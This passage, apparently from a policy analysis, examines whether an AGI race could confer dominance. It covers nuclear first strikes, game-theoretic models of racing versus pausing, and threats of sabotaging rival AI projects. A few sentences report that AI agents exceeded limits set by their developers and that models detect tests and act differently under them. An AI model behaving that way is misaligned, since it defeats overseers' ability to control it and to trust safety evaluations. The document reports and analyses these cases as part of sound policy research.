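Before attacking, a state with a large lead would have to expect nearly all of its rival's weapons to fail. Suppose the rival has 200 warheads it could use to retaliate, and the attacker has a 99% chance of stopping each one by some means. If the outcomes are independent, on average two warheads would get through. The chance that none does is 0.99^200, or about 13%.

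| Chance of stopping each warhead | Expected number that get through | Chance that none gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20 | Less than one in a billion |
| 99% | 2 | 13% |
| 99.9% | 0.2 | 82% |
| 99.99% | 0.02 | 98% |

In reality the outcomes would not be independent. If ten submarines carried 20 warheads each and the attacker had a 99% chance of sinking each submarine, its chance of complete success would rise to about 90%. But if it missed even one submarine, 20 warheads would survive. A single mistake, such as the AI confusing decoys with submarines everywhere, could also ruin the whole attack.

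The attacker would not know these percentages precisely, because nobody can rehearse a strike on another country's entire arsenal. Lalwani asks what a president would do if officials said an AI system had located every Chinese nuclear weapon with complete certainty. The president might wonder whether China had fooled the system, and could find out only by launching hundreds or thousands of nuclear weapons.

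Some strategists think stopping most of the warheads would be valuable even if a few got through. The United States has long followed this approach, known as *damage limitation*, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Critics reply that even a tenth of Russia's or China's arsenal would devastate the country. The disagreement is about how much loss a government would accept, so technology cannot settle it. A government willing to lose two cities could threaten a strong but imperfect first strike, though its advantage would fall short of the one Bostrom defined.

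### What a superintelligence might invent

People already know about all these obstacles. A superintelligence might find a method that no strategist has imagined, just as a general in 1900 could not have planned for the atomic bomb.

This objection proves that no list of countermeasures can guarantee that deterrence will survive. It does not show that a disarming weapon is possible, that the leading state would find one before its rivals adapted, or that a president would trust it. A government has good reason to study a danger it cannot rule out, but that uncertainty gives it little reason to expect that winning a race would bring dominance.

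Fearon compares the objection to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go. If the defender disconnects its command system from outside networks, the objector can imagine an AI that brainwashes the officers who run it. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI with that ability, but says nuclear weapons might then be among the smaller problems. He adds that if such godlike powers were possible, racing to acquire them would make little sense, because no country could safely trust its own leaders with them. In his view, the rational policy would be to stop everyone's work on them.

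He also argues that some limits would apply to any intelligence. AI cannot break the laws of physics, and it cannot predict a coin toss without detailed information about it. A general who chose a submarine's route by tossing coins in private would therefore keep the route secret until the order went out. Geist argues that combining enough sensor data to locate a whole arsenal may also be too hard for any computer. Winter-Levy is not sure about this stronger claim.

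The argument for these limits is more convincing for prediction than for detection. A rival can make a truck's movements unpredictable by choosing its route with a coin toss, but that does not stop a satellite from spotting the truck now. Fearon's case therefore depends mainly on the rival's ability to hide its weapons, build more of them and find other ways to deliver them.

All of that takes time. Winter-Levy and Lalwani think the outcome depends on whether a state's AI improves faster than its rivals can adapt, and they acknowledge that a sudden leap could change their conclusion. A rival could see the leading state launching thousands of satellites and would have years to prepare. But if better AI suddenly let the leading state find missile launchers in data it already collected, the rival might notice nothing. This possibility is the most serious weakness in the argument that deterrence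 will hold, because automated research is likely to improve software faster than anything else.

Even so, Fearon's argument is strong enough to cast doubt on the value of a lead. If he is right, the prospect of reaching AGI first would not justify an arms race or an attack on a rival. He is more worried that AI will help individuals and small groups obtain biological and chemical weapons.

### Outgrowing a rival

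A state might instead dominate through its economy, by outgrowing the rest of the world in the way that Forethought describes.

A large economy would not by itself overcome a nuclear deterrent. A country with 99% of the world's output could offer great rewards and impose severe sanctions. But even if America's economy grew from a thousand to a million times the size of North Korea's, North Korea's leaders would still have no obvious reason to give up the weapons that keep them in power.

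Economic dominance could still matter because it would pay for the satellites, drones and interceptors that Pimpale describes. It would also let the leader attract other countries with loans, medicines and cheap technology, leaving its rival safe from invasion but with few allies. Delaney notes that even a state able to defeat its rival might choose not to, because a confrontation would take resources from a fast-growing economy and sacrifice the gains from trade.

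Whether one country could outgrow the others by so much depends partly on how economies absorb new technology. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that countries gain power more by spreading general-purpose technologies through many industries than by inventing them first. In the late nineteenth century, for example, Germany led in the chemical industry, but the United States was better at spreading machine tools across its factories and training mechanical engineers to use them, and it became the leading industrial power.

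Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, similarly expect AI to spread slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish progress in AI methods from the slower work of building useful products and changing how organisations operate. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric power because owners first had to redesign them around it. If AI follows this pattern, a country with better engineers, more robots and businesses more willing to adopt AI could gain more from the technology than a rival with a slightly better model. China's AI Plus programme would then be a more serious bid for power than a secret project to build superintelligence.

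AI may be adopted faster than earlier technologies because, unlike them, it can teach people how to use it. If an AI could do a whole job, companies might reorganise around it much faster than factories did around electricity. The argument about slow adoption also doesn't apply to military uses, since an intelligence agency could use a secret model to break into a rival's networks before any car factory had adopted it.

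### The view that there is no finish line

The idea of winning a race is misleading if power comes from spreading AI rather than inventing it. The Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes the writer Dan Wang, who expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if an American one builds a superintelligence. Wang doubts that America could keep a monopoly on it, just as it could not keep one on the atomic bomb. He prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", which would require more electricity, a stronger manufacturing base, and companies and workers who know how to use AI.

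The strongest version of this view holds that no single moment would decide the contest. A rival that stayed six months behind would get every capability six months later, and its nuclear weapons would protect it in the meantime. The leader would earn more and might win more customers and allies, but it would have to keep competing the next year. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that the word "race" implies a clearly defined goal. Countries compete over economic growth, for instance, but there is no "GDP race", because no level of output would end the competition.

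America's nuclear monopoly partly supports Wang, since it lasted only four years and did not let Washington dictate to Moscow. But the United States had few bombs at first, and Winter-Levy notes that American leaders also held back because they did not want to start another war or look like the aggressor. Leaders with a stronger weapon and fewer scruples might behave differently.

In the Lowy Institute article, Sam Roggeveen writes that the race for the bomb mattered a great deal during the Second World War, because the war would have gone very differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built one first. Coming second or third mattered less in the Cold War. Whether being first in AI is decisive may therefore depend on how hostile the rivals already are.

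Wang's view fails if the leader can use even a six-month lead to do something irreversible, such as disarming its rival or permanently stopping its rival's AI programme. The view is fairly easy to accept for anyone who thinks nuclear deterrence will survive, but expecting a sudden breakthrough against submarines is a good reason to reject it. The obstacles to a splendid first strike make Wang's view more likely to be right, at least while AI progress is slow enough for rivals to respond.

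### When fear of disarmament is enough

A rival government could act before it is certain of losing its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than its real capabilities or even how close anyone is to AGI. If Chinese leaders feared that American AI was about to find all their missiles, they might respond dangerously even if they were wrong.

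Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect several such responses. A frightened state might build more warheads, move its launchers faster and more often, or let junior officers fire without orders from the capital. Each would make a first strike harder but could also cause an accident or an unauthorised launch. The danger would be greatest in countries with fewer resources and less experience of managing nuclear weapons, such as India and Pakistan.

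A state might also adopt *launch on warning*, firing its missiles as soon as sensors reported an attack. This keeps the missiles from being destroyed on the ground, but a false alarm could start a nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might particularly appeal to weaker states that were falling behind, and they treat the Soviet Dead Hand as a precedent. They also warn that fear of a first strike could make both sides quicker to fire in a crisis.

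Russia's behaviour suggests that states act on such fears early. American missile defences could not stop a full Russian attack, but Russia's worries about them and about America's withdrawal from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty appear to have contributed to its development of Poseidon. Pimpale expects similar reactions long before any state could carry out the strike he describes. Rivals might expand their arsenals, threaten each other's satellites, or attack the AI companies and chip factories behind the suspected advantage.

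The Shenzhen understanding between Trump and Xi does little to prevent a nuclear launch made out of fear of being disarmed. Even if both countries kept humans involved in major military decisions, a human could still approve the launch.

Rivals would struggle to reassure each other because AI is harder to count than missiles or aircraft. The United States could show China how many interceptors it had built, but it could not easily prove that it had no secret AI system capable of finding Chinese launchers. Cautious planners in each country might therefore assume that the other had such a system.

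## When stopping is in a state's own interest

A state that doubts it could disarm its rival has less reason to race, but it must still consider what the rival will do. If China would race whatever America did, an American pause might achieve little. If China would also prefer to stop, the two countries might be racing only because neither trusts the other. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices that depend on other people's choices, helps distinguish these situations.

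### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust game

People who think a pause is impossible usually describe a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. The American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that Roussel and colleagues quote, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

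The table shows such a game, with illustrative numbers from *Against racing to AGI*. Each cell gives State A's payoff first and State B's second.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and only 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and nothing by holding back. A therefore races whatever B does. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by holding back. Promising to hold back doesn't help, because each would gain by breaking the promise.

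Now suppose a race is more dangerous. In the next table, each state loses two more points whenever at least one of them races, because losing control would harm both.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | −2, 2 |
| A races | 2, −2 | 0, 0 |

A now does better by holding back if B does too, because 3 is more than 2. But if B races, A still prefers to race. Katzke and Futerman say informed governments are in this kind of *trust game*, which economists also call a stag hunt or a coordination game. Mutual restraint and a race are both stable, because neither state gains by changing course alone.

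With these payoffs, A should hold back if it is at least two-thirds sure that B will. If a race lowered both states' payoffs by another two points, A would need to be only 40% sure. A greater shared danger thus removes the temptation to cheat and reduces the trust each side needs.

*Against racing to AGI* lowers the payoff from a mutual race from 2 to 1 because of the danger, and the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 3 because the winner might not gain a decisive advantage. This weakens the case for racing but does not quite produce a trust game. A state would still do better by racing if its rival raced, and would get 3 either way if its rival held back. However, these numbers leave out the possibility that losing control would be much worse than a rival's victory. Including it could make holding back the better choice when the rival does too.

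### How much the shared danger has to cost

The idea of modelling an AI race as a trade of safety for speed goes back to *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In its model, each team has a level of skill and chooses how many safety precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest score, its skill minus its precautions, builds the first AI. The fewer precautions that team took, the more likely its AI is to cause a disaster.

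If no team knows how skilled anyone is, the chance of disaster is

1 − μ ÷ (e × n)

Here n is the number of teams, e is their hostility on a scale from 0 to 1, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. The chance of disaster is zero if μ is larger than e × n. When μ is 1, two fully hostile teams have a 50% chance of disaster and five have an 80% chance. With μ still at 1, two teams that are half as hostile take full precautions, and the chance falls to zero.

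Information can make the race more dangerous. If the two bitter enemies learn exactly how skilled each of them is, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader with a close rival cuts precautions to stay ahead. This is another reason to prefer inspectors who report only whether a country is keeping an agreement.

The model's case for stopping depends on governments considering a disaster worse than losing to a rival. It therefore does not apply to bitter enemies, for whom a disaster is no worse than losing.

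RAND researchers allowed for that in a later model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose between developing AGI at an ordinary pace and accelerating. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost, k. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma when

(0.5 − x) × G > k

G is the extra value of coming first rather than second, and x is the chance that a careful country beats an accelerating one. The left-hand side is therefore what a country gains by accelerating alone, before subtracting the shared loss. If k exceeds this gain, the countries are in a trust game.

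Both tables above fit this formula. Suppose coming first is worth 5.5, coming second is worth 0.5, and a careful country has a 10% chance of beating an accelerating one. Accelerating alone then raises a country's chance of coming first from 50% to 90%, a gain of 0.4 × 5, or 2. A shared harm of 1 produces the prisoner's dilemma in the first table, and a shared harm of 3 produces the trust game in the second.

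Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts for many rounds, in any of which AGI might arrive. Until it does, each country earns ordinary returns from AI. Even in a prisoner's dilemma, the countries can hold back if careful development earns enough in the meantime. Suppose accelerating alone gives a country a net gain of one point. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, mutual restraint has to earn only 0.11 points a round more than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50%, it has to earn a full point more. Restraint is therefore harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, unless the shared danger has already turned the race into a game of trust.

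Repeated games often produce cooperation because players can punish a cheat in the next round. A country could threaten to accelerate permanently if its rival ever accelerated. But this threat works only if the country can detect cheating, and it may have no chance to retaliate if the rival builds AGI first.

The RAND model also assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. If American leaders thought the danger was large and Chinese leaders thought it was small, China could still gain by accelerating, whatever America did, and America would be right not to trust it. Real governments also have more than two choices. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents another RAND model, in which the United States and China end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would bring the most economic growth.

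### The thresholds for a pause

In a May 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Roussel and colleagues tried to calculate how bad losing control would have to be before a state chose to pause. Two of the seven researchers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which wants a moratorium, but anyone can check the algebra and try other numbers.

Their model uses six quantities:

- **C** is the cost of losing control, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1.
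- **W** is the winner's advantage. Losing safely is worth 1 − W, so a loser gets nothing when W is 1.
- **s** is the chance that a racing state's system is safe, which they set at 0.85. A pausing state's system is always safe.
- **Δ** is the capability gap between the frontrunner and the laggard.
- **σ** is technological uncertainty.
- **B**, equal to (1 − s) ÷ σ, is the boost a state gets from racing against a pausing rival.

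σ measures how much luck affects who wins. Roussel and colleagues describe it as uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence, but in their equations somebody always wins. If both states race or both pause, the frontrunner's chance of winning is 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), which is 50% when the states are equal.

A state pauses, provided its rival also pauses, when

C ≥ [W ÷ (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × P(rival wins) − 1

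It pauses even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW ÷ (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × P(rival wins) − 1

P(rival wins) is the rival's chance when both states make the same choice.

For two equal states with σ = 0.1 and W = 1, B is 1.5, and a racing state beats a pausing one 82% of the time. The first formula gives 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. The second gives 5.67 × 3.48 × 0.5 − 1, or 8.86. The table shows other cases.

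| Case | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| Equal states, W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.81 | 5.91 |
| Equal states, W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.76 | 2.16 |
| Frontrunner with Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | Any cost | 1.35 |
| Laggard with Δ = 0.2, W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 3.56 | 16.38 |

Two equal states race if the cost C is below 1.59 and pause without any agreement if it is above 8.86. Between those values they are in a trust game, where each should pause only if it is sure enough that its rival will. The confidence required falls quickly as C rises, from 79% when C is 2 to 20% when C is 5.

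A smaller winner's advantage makes pausing more attractive. Fearon doubts that a lead in AI could overcome a nuclear deterrent, which is one reason to put W below 1. If W is 0.7, the two thresholds fall to 0.81 and 5.91. A larger role for luck has a similar effect, because cutting corners then has less influence on who wins.

When one state is ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing. If the gap between them, Δ, is 0.2, the frontrunner has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice. It pauses alone once the cost reaches 1.35, because it will probably win anyway and racing would only endanger its victory. The laggard does not pause until the cost reaches 3.56, even if the frontrunner has paused. Between those costs, the laggard races while the frontrunner pauses, which raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%.

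This result lends some support to Americans who expect China to exploit a pause. But it doesn't follow that America should race, because in this range pausing is the frontrunner's best choice even when it knows the laggard won't pause. To change the laggard's mind, the frontrunner could try to persuade it that losing control would be worse than it thinks, or reduce W by promising to share the benefits of winning.

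Nobody knows how many months of lead would correspond to a Δ of 0.2, or whether σ is closer to 0.1 or 0.2. The thresholds are therefore useful for seeing what makes restraint easier or harder, but not for predicting when a government will stop.

### A pause in which states still build superintelligence

The model's main weakness for judging a moratorium is that a "pausing" state can still win. If two equal states both pause, each has a 50% chance of building superintelligence first, with no danger to anyone. Pausing in the model therefore means developing the capability carefully, not giving it up. In Abraham and colleagues' model, too, one country always builds AGI.

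This makes the case for a moratorium look stronger than it is, because states get the safety of a moratorium without losing their chance to win. A frontrunner with a gap of 0.2 keeps its 88% chance of winning when both sides pause, so it gives up almost nothing. Pausing alone also looks more useful than it would be. A careful state has an 18% chance of beating an equal rival that races, and nobody loses control if it wins, but a state that had stopped building could not win at all.

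*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 forum essay, offers a better model of giving the capability up. If neither side builds superintelligence, nothing changes. If only one side builds it, that side either wins or loses control. The game becomes one of trust when the chance of losing control exceeds

gain from winning ÷ (gain from winning + loss from catastrophe)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 10%. The essay partly replies to the writer Hunter Ash, who thought states would reach an agreement only if the risk were well above 50%. He would be right only if a catastrophe were no worse than winning is good.

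Applying this approach to Roussel and colleagues' numbers shows how much the meaning of "pause" matters. Suppose "nobody builds it" is worth 0.5, halfway between winning and losing, and a state is certain to win if it builds while its rival does not. W is still 1, s is 0.85 and σ is 0.1.

| Question | If pausing means careful development | If pausing means giving it up |
|---|---|---|
| At what C does an equal state stop if its rival does? | 1.59 | 2.33 |
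| At what C does a frontrunner with Δ = 0.2 stop if its rival does? | Any cost | 2.33 |
| At what C does that laggard stop if its rival does? | 3.56 | 2.33 |
| At what C does an equal state stop even if its rival races? | 8.86 | No cost is high enough |
| If C is 5, how sure must an equal state be that its rival will stop? | 20% | 52% |

Under a real moratorium, the frontrunner would give up much more, because it would lose its 88% chance of winning. The laggard would give up less, because it would escape a race it expected to lose. If the United States is ahead, it would therefore be harder to persuade than the original model implies, and China would be easier to persuade.

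The threshold of 2.33 depends on how much a government likes the world without superintelligence. A government that badly wanted faster growth and new medicines might value that world at only 0.2, and would stop only if C were at least 4.33. One that was happy with things as they are might value it at 0.8 and would stop once C reached 0.33, a lower threshold than under careful development. Neither would stop alone, whatever the value of C, because if the rival races anyway, stopping gives up the chance of winning without making the world safer.

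Both models also assume that only the first superintelligence counts, because it prevents or defeats any later one. Dropping this assumption strengthens the case for stopping. If the loser finished its own system and that system could also escape, two careless projects would be more dangerous than one. If each carried an independent 15% risk, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 28%. A state that stopped alone would then make everyone safer, and under the assumptions above it would choose to stop once the cost of catastrophe reached 2.83. This possibility should matter more to people who doubt that the first superintelligence could dominate its rivals.

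Roussel and colleagues also optimistically assume in their model that careful development is perfectly safe. If careful developers still had a 5% chance of losing control and a racer had the same speed advantage, two equal states would need a cost of about 2.7 before they paused together, compared with 1.59.

### How likely and how bad losing control would be

The thresholds are very sensitive to the danger of racing. In the model, s also determines how much faster a racer goes, so the table below keeps B at 1.5 and changes only the danger. The states are equal and W is 1.

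| Chance that a racer loses control | C at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | C at which it pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37.8 | 171 |
| 5% | 6.8 | 32 |
| 15% | 1.59 | 8.86 |
| 30% | 0.29 | 3.06 |

A government that believed racing carried a 30% risk of catastrophe would pause alongside its rival even if it thought a catastrophe would be only slightly worse than losing. If it put the risk at 1%, it would pause only if it thought a catastrophe would be nearly 40 times as bad as winning would be good. Some people would accept that figure for human extinction, but it would be harder to justify for a disaster from which most countries recovered.

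Roussel and colleagues base their 15% on surveys of AI researchers. They note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%. In the large 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of an outcome about that bad at 10% or more. Respondents to an earlier survey gave a combined 31% chance to a bad or extremely bad outcome. The 15% falls within this range, but Roussel and colleagues chose it by judgement rather than calculating it from the answers.

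The surveys also asked about advanced AI in general, whereas the important figure for the model is how much more dangerous a race would be than careful development. A researcher who expected disaster at any pace would give a high estimate, but that estimate would not be a reason to prefer careful development to racing.

Rendall and colleagues also report that 40% of researchers in the 2023 survey saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. This includes systems well short of superintelligence, which people might still be able to stop. Together, the surveys show that many experts consider the danger serious, but they cannot establish whether the right estimate is 5% or 30%.

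More direct evidence comes from 2026, when AI agents at leading American laboratories several times went beyond the limits their developers had set. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of such behaviour by OpenAI, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. They also point out that leading models can often detect tests and sometimes behave differently as a result. Good test results are therefore weaker evidence of safety than they seem.

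These incidents are a reason to lower s, since they show capable systems ignoring limits in practice. They are weaker evidence about C, because they caused far less damage than a superintelligence might. They were also not full losses of control, because people could still stop the agents. Early failures could give developers a chance to fix the problem while mistakes still do limited damage, but only if developers have time to act on the warnings, which a race makes less likely.

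OpenAI did act on one. In September 2026 Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests. The problem is evidence for a lower s, but the decision suggests that developers sometimes catch such problems and accept a commercial loss. However, shelving a product is much easier than giving up the research behind it, and one company's decision is weak evidence of what a government would do if it feared losing to a rival.

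C is harder to measure than s because it compares a catastrophe with winning, and people disagree about both. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning enormously. That would lower C even if the leader considered extinction terrible. A leader who expected winning to bring only a few years of faster growth would have a very high C.

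### Whether governments' estimates have moved

States act on the dangers they perceive, and Roussel and colleagues argue that concern about AI is growing. In 2023 more than 30,000 people signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Later that year President Biden required developers to share safety test results with the government, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, which expressed concern about catastrophic risks. Several governments then set up AI safety institutes. Roussel and colleagues conclude that losing control of AI has gone from a fringe concern to a mainstream political priority in under three years.

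This evidence is strong for researchers but weaker for governments. Most of the official actions included date from 2023 and 2024, and the US government later changed direction. Rendall and colleagues report that cuts in early 2025 targeted all of the government's probationary employees, which meant dismissing most federal AI staff, including those working on AI safety.

Both sides have started to say more about the danger. Trump, who had dismissed it in September 2026, spoke of safety regulations after the Shenzhen meeting, and *Qiushi* published its warning about human survival the same month. However, a state gives up little by making such statements unless limits on research follow.

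American voters seem more worried than their government. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* cites a Pew survey from February 2026 in which 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and only 2% thought it was advancing too slowly. Their opinion affects policy only if politicians expect to lose votes over it. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that governing parties plan around elections, so a president might prefer a visible lead now to protection from a disaster that might happen under a successor.

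According to the essay, Amodei and Elon Musk, who both lead AI companies, have each put the chance of disaster at 10% or more. That would be enough for a trust game if they thought disaster was at least nine times as bad as winning was good. But they do not control national policy. Governments rarely publish such estimates, so outsiders have to judge what governments believe from what they do.

In a trust game, even a government that is terrified of losing control will race if it expects its rival to, so racing does not prove that a government considers the danger small. A better test is whether it offers to stop if the other side verifiably stops too. A government in a trust game would want its rival to accept, while one in a prisoner's dilemma would gain nothing by keeping such a bargain. The results that Washington and Beijing have announced from their 2026 talks include no such offer.

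## Whether threats of sabotage would hold

A government that cannot trust its rival to stop might try to force it to by threatening sabotage, which is the idea behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The threat works only if a state can notice a dangerous project in time, recognise that it has gone too far, set it back by a useful amount, and be willing to attack a nuclear-armed country. The target also has to expect all this. Critics have found problems with each of these conditions, and Hendrycks and Khoja replied to most of the objections in September 2025.

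### Seeing a rival's progress

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence. Governments can usually see nuclear missiles coming, but they might not see an AI project if a rival hid its data centre or spread the training across many sites. Even a government that knew about the data centres might misjudge the AI inside them, because a better algorithm can make a project much more dangerous without any new construction.

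David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that developers cannot predict how good even their own next model will be at finding software flaws. A finished model can also improve considerably with further training or better tools. A foreign government would know even less. Abecassis also finds the proposal circular, because Hendrycks and his co-authors expect the threat of sabotage to help states obtain inspections, but a state needs something like inspections to tell which projects to threaten.

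Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility and sudden breakthroughs would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They also expect intelligence agencies to watch AI projects closely, since spying on rivals' technology is part of their job.

This reply shows that MAIM does not cause the problem, but deterrence still has to work despite it. Spies would help, because an employee might reveal a new algorithm that no satellite could detect. Predicting what the algorithm would lead to is harder, and Delaney notes that China could follow American research accurately and still misjudge its consequences. A rival would probably know that a large project existed, but not how close it was to superintelligence.

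### Recognising when to act

Because AI improves gradually, Wildeford and Delaney expect salami-slicing here too, with no single American step towards superintelligence large enough to justify an attack.

Hendrycks proposes fully automated AI research as the line that no state may cross. But automation is gradual too. Anthropic estimates that Claude already leads about a quarter of the company's AI research. It is unclear whether China should act when that share reaches 50%, 90% or 100%, and China could not verify the figure.

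The line might also come too late. The MIRI essay warns that a company could turn agents that write ordinary software into automated AI researchers with little visible preparation. Some experts think the resulting intelligence explosion could move too fast for a rival to respond.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give rivals months or years. They also argue that a threat need not be precise. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. They have not said how destructive, and no rival seems to want to test the threshold. Delaney gives a similar example. Russian pilots do not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot them down, but they would probably be bolder if they knew that no country would.

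Vague threats can therefore deter, at least when people know roughly what they are doing. A pilot knows when he is flying towards a border, and a hacker knows when he has shut down a power grid. But a company that improves its coding agents may not know whether it has started an intelligence explosion, and its government may know even less. Regular talks, which Hendrycks and Khoja recommend, could reduce this uncertainty but would not remove it.

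Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, for example at large concentrations of advanced chips. Rivals could see such concentrations more easily and would have more time to act. But this line would also prevent or delay many useful kinds of AI. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that states could use earlier lines if automated research proved too close to superintelligence, but they think this would require better inspections.

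### How long sabotage would delay a project

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined government for long, because the government could rebuild a data centre or move the work elsewhere. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr repeats an objection he first made with his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

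Abecassis has seen the same problem in war games. Players representing the two countries often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects without stopping either. He acknowledges that the sample is small, and players' choices are weak evidence of what real attacks would achieve.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that large data centres are too hot to put underground easily, and that powerful states could interrupt the supply of new chips for months or years. They add that protecting a project against such sabotage would take money and time away from research. In any case, they want sabotage only to gain time.

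A temporary delay could still remove the main reason to race. If the United States were six months ahead and sabotage delayed it by six months, China could catch up without destroying the American project. The prospect of a decisive strategic advantage would then disappear, at least for a while. Delay does less to prevent a loss of control, because the project would resume and its engineers might hurry to make up lost time.

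Sabotage, like limits on computing power, would become less effective as better algorithms reduced the need for large data centres. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore expect deterrence to slow AI for a time rather than stop it permanently.

### What sabotage has achieved before

Attacks on nuclear programmes are the closest precedents. They have usually gained time, but they have also encouraged governments to hide what remained.

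In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Iraq never obtained plutonium from it and, already at war with Iran, did not retaliate against Israel at the time. But Saddam Hussein then greatly expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, another route to a bomb. Foreign intelligence agencies missed most of this work until inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War.

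Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, though neither has officially admitted it. The MIRI essay puts the damage at about 11% of the centrifuges that the worm could have affected. Iran replaced the broken machines and kept accumulating enriched uranium. The worm also spread to computers in other countries, which exposed the operation. American prosecutors later charged Iranians linked to the Revolutionary Guards with cyberattacks on dozens of American banks. Many analysts consider those attacks retaliation.

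The 2015 nuclear deal achieved more than the Stuxnet worm. Iran put about two-thirds of its installed centrifuges into storage and admitted more inspectors. This gives some support to Hendrycks and Khoja's view that sabotage is a step towards enforceable agreements, although economic sanctions probably did more than sabotage to bring Iran to the negotiations. The deal did not last either. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran later enriched uranium to a higher level than before.

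In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. President Trump said the attack had "obliterated" them. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that Iran's nuclear program had been delayed by only a few months, while the Pentagon later put the delay at up to two years. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American air base in Qatar. It also suspended cooperation with international inspectors, who could no longer verify the location of more than 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium.

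The attacks did not end the conflict, and the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again by March 2026. During that war, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so attacks on data centres are no longer unthinkable, at least in countries without nuclear weapons.

These precedents could understate or overstate how well sabotage of AI would work. Iraq could pursue a bomb in another way after losing its reactor, whereas a company that lost its chips would have to buy more from the same few factories. A one-year delay would also matter more in a race where the lead is six months than in a nuclear programme that lasts for decades. But copies of the company's algorithms and models could survive elsewhere. Most importantly, neither Iraq nor Iran had nuclear weapons to deter such attacks.

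### Whether a state would attack a nuclear-armed rival

Training an AI model is ordinary business today, while firing missiles at a data centre would be an act of war. Wildeford and Delaney argue that MAIM would work only if governments came to see both acts very differently and were confident that superintelligence was about to let a rival dominate them. Without that confidence, Chinese leaders might choose to risk American domination rather than a nuclear war.

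A cyberattack would be less provocative, but it would not be safe. Wildeford and Delaney note that the American nuclear strategy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Hendrycks and Khoja use much the same threat as their example of a vague threat that works. This is a problem for their argument, because if American threats deter cyberattacks, they could also deter the ones MAIM relies on.

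A Chinese missile strike meant only to destroy a data centre might also look like the beginning of a nuclear war. China's long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads, and Delaney notes that the United States apparently could not tell in advance that a particular strike was conventional.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that ideas about acceptable behaviour change as the danger changes. Someone in 1930 would have thought it absurd for two countries to keep the peace by threatening to destroy each other. Hendrycks and Khoja see a bid for total dominance as the real aggression, and sabotage as self-defence. They also think intelligence agencies would need little persuasion to spy on AI projects and prepare cyberattacks against them.

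Some American strategists have begun to think this way. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes, a former White House official, urged the United States to consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if China were about to reach AGI first. He wanted agencies to work out what intelligence would justify an attack and to weigh the risk of a general war. The proposal is far from government policy, but the idea is no longer confined to people who work on AI safety.

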